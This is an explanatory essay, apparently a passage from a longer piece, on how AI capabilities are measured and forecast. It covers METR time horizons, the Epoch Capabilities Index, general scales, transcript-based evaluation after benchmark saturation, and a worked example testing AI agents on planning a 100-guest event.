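| About 45 seconds | 99% |

The last row is an extrapolation and isn't meant literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. But the table does show why a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model will reliably finish a day's work.

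The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one task of that length may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

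The trend in METR's time horizons is more stable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

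The choice of tasks affects the estimated trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time for AI time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Starting from a 12-hour time horizon, a year of doubling every 165 days gives about 55 hours, while every 131 days gives about 83.

The time-horizon measure is least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for forecasting. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged set had measured human completion times. The best models also succeed at most of the tasks, so a few results determine where the curve crosses 50%. For the model that made Cotra revise her forecast, the 95% interval for the horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less. Since May it has warned that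 values above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

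A horizon measured on tasks that a program can mark shouldn't be applied to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's use in their own research. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios probably mean little, because Naam estimated the horizons from another index and the companies' work is much messier than METR's tasks. But METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, so a large gap is unsurprising.

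### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the general scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines whole benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the available scores.

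This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have an α of 1, but one has a difficulty of 0 and the other 3. An older model scores 88% on the first, and a newer one scores 27% on the second. Since σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−1) is about 0.27, the older model's capability is 0 + 2 = 2 and the newer one's is 3 − 1 = 2, so the index would rate them the same.

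In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. GPT-5 scores 150. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. Someone choosing a model to write software should look at the software scores, even though they rest on fewer benchmarks.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) tries to explain why a model succeeds or fails. It provides 18 rubrics for rating what a task demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding of other people's minds. *Scales++* (2025) uses these rubrics to choose smaller sets of test questions, with GPT-4o rating each question from 0 to 5 on each rubric.

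A model's results on the rated tasks give its ability on each scale. Two models might both score 60% on a benchmark, one failing mainly when the arithmetic is hard and the other when it has to guess what somebody wants. Their ability profiles would show this difference, which the average would hide. Unlike IQ, which compares a person with other people, these levels don't depend on who else took the test.

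The ratings can also help predict whether a model will succeed at a task it hasn't been tested on, even one from a new benchmark, which is usually what someone choosing a model wants to know. The prediction depends on the rater judging the task's demands correctly, which seems much easier for an exam question than for three months of planning.

### The problem of units

None of these measures has a natural unit of ability. A model that gets 60% on a maths test is probably better at maths than one that gets 40%, but it isn't 50% better, because adding easy questions to the test would change the ratio between their scores. Averaging many benchmarks doesn't necessarily solve this, since designers tend to write new benchmarks that distinguish well between the models available at the time.

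The Epoch index has equal steps only because its formula assumes them. Replacing the S-shaped curve with another that fitted the scores about as well could change the gaps between models, though it would barely change their order.

Time horizons are measured in hours, which are a real unit with a real zero, but an hour of human work isn't a unit of ability either. The model that Cotra wrote about in March came out two and a half months after the previous leader and raised the horizon from about five hours to about 12. If hours measured ability, that one release would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to the model before it. Perhaps the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder. Steady progress by AI would then produce an exponential curve of time horizons.

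Measuring progress in doublings instead of hours helps, but Nguyen and Fithian found that doublings aren't equally hard either. For AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between task length and difficulty will be regular for tasks longer than about 30 hours.

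Despite this objection, all of the measures can support a claim that one model is better than another at the kind of work tested, if the gap is large compared with the uncertainty. A time horizon can also support a forecast of next year's time horizon, and the general scales can help explain a failure. None of the measures can support a claim that AI is halfway to human intelligence, and claims that progress has sped up need care. When Epoch AI found an acceleration in three measures, it warned that those measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

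### After the scores stop separating models

A test's transcripts can still be informative after every model gets the answers right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) checks whether the way models solve easy questions predicts how well they will do on hard ones.

The researchers counted a question as saturated if the three best models of the previous six months had all answered it correctly. An AI judge then compared pairs of correct transcripts, one from a new model and one from an older model of known ability, and chose the transcript that showed more capability. The researchers used these judgements to predict the new models' ability on the remaining, harder questions.

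Across 16 new models, these predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assumed each new model was only as good as the average older one. That baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better, and simply extrapolating the trend might have beaten it too. Still, comparing transcripts in pairs worked much better than rating them one at a time or measuring features such as length, so the judge's comparisons apparently provided useful information.

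The method did best in programming and cybersecurity, and its advantage wasn't statistically significant in mathematics or science. It depended a lot on seeing the models' reasoning, which companies often hide. Removing the reasoning made its errors three to four times as large in every subject except mathematics. With the reasoning hidden, the method still beat the baseline on all six commercial models the researchers tried in programming.

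The method failed badly in early 2025, when the first widely available reasoning models came out. In mathematics, the error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models from the same months, and the judges consistently rated the reasoning models too low. Transcripts can make an old benchmark useful for longer, but they are least reliable when a new kind of system arrives, which is when forecasters most want a warning.

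### An example: an event for 100 guests

Suppose someone says AI agents can't organise an event for 100 guests. A testable version of this claim is that in March 2027, no agent on sale to the public, given email, a phone line, a web browser and a payment card, can organise a one-day event for 100 guests about as reliably as a working event planner.

The testers find 40 organisations that already intend to hold an event, such as a charity dinner, a reunion or a small conference. Each writes a brief with a date, a city and a budget. The testers randomly assign 20 briefs to an agent and 20 to human planners. In both groups, people do the physical work, such as carrying chairs, and follow written instructions.

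The testers can't repeat a real event with controlled changes, so they also run simulations in which a program plays the suppliers and guests. They run each brief four times, each with a different mishap, such as the caterer cancelling or 15 guests changing their replies. The simulations help explain failures, but simulated suppliers are too predictable for these runs to count towards the main result.

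Under the **elicitation budget**, engineers get two weeks and five practice briefs to prepare the harness, with advice from the model's developer. They may not change the harness afterwards. The agent may spend up to $2,000 on computing per event.

An event passes only if it meets all 12 requirements. For example, it must happen on the agreed date and within budget, every guest with an allergy must get suitable food, and the client must spend no more than six hours on it. The last requirement is that the client would use the same planner again. Clients will probably notice if their planner is an AI, so two experienced planners also mark the records with the names removed. For both AI and human planners, a supervisor steps in if a mistake would endanger guests or lose the venue, and the event then counts as a failure.

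The baseline comes from human planners with three to ten years of experience. Suppose 17 of their 20 events pass. The testers set the agent's pass mark at 14 out of 20, because a planner with an 85% success rate would score below 14 only about 2% of the time.

**The forecast.** Before the test, a forecaster writes down how good today's agents might be, and for each possibility the chance that some agent will reach the mark in a repeat of the test a year later:

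| True success rate today | Forecaster's belief | Chance that an agent reaches the mark in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 15% |
| 40% | 25% | 60% |
| 85% | 5% | 98% |

Together these give a chance of 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.98, or about 30%. If the testers ran only one event and the agent failed, Bayes' theorem would lower this to about 24%. With twenty events, the testers could tell the three possibilities apart almost with certainty.

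If the agent passes none of the 20, the claim about March 2027 is well supported, because the agent's true success rate under these conditions is probably below 14%. The forecaster then lowers their probability for next year to 15%.

The testers should still look at each requirement separately. If the agent met each one 75% of the time, and the misses were independent, it would meet all 12 only 3% of the time. At 90% it would meet them all 28% of the time, and at 98.5%, 83% of the time. An agent with no passes might therefore be closer to success than it looks. If last year's agents met a third of the requirements and this year's met three-quarters, 15% is probably too low. If most failures happened because venues blocked the agent's phone number, the testers should fix that and run the test again.

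Suppose instead that the agent passes nine of the 20. Agents can clearly organise such an event, but not reliably. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 23% to 69%, and few couples would accept that success rate for a wedding. The forecaster raises the probability for next year to 60%. The cause of the failures also matters. If eight of the 11 came from late changes to the guest list, a person could handle those changes, and the agent would already be useful.

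Finally, suppose the agent passes 18. It has reached the mark, so the original claim is false for events like these. The result doesn't show that AI is now better than human planners, because with so few events the agent could be anywhere from about 15 percentage points worse to 25 points better. The sceptic can fairly make a new claim, with a new date, about events for 1,000 guests, but it wouldn't be fair to say after the result that charity dinners never counted.

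### What each kind of evidence allows one to say

The claim that a system **"fails now"** needs a test like this one, with enough attempts, decent elicitation and a check that the task was possible. Seeing a chatbot get one guest list wrong shows only that it failed once. The claim should include a date and a description of the set-up, such as "this agent passed none of 20 events in March 2027".

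**"Probably not within a year"** is a forecast, and a failed test is only part of the evidence for it. The rest comes from the trend in partial scores, the record of similar tasks and how hard developers are working on the problem. After the result of none out of 20, the forecaster's 15% depends entirely on an earlier guess about how fast agents improve, so critics should question that guess. On METR's software tasks, the time horizon has recently been doubling nearly three times a year, so this wording is risky for a similar task that agents almost complete today. A number is also better than "probably" because it lets people check the forecast later.

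A claim that AI cannot do a task needs a reason that also applies to systems nobody has built yet, such as a theorem whose assumptions fit them or, less conclusively, a well-tested account of what a particular method lacks. A score of 0 out of 20, or even 0 out of 2,000, isn't enough. It is hard to think of a reason that would rule out event planning, since human planners do most of the work by email and phone.
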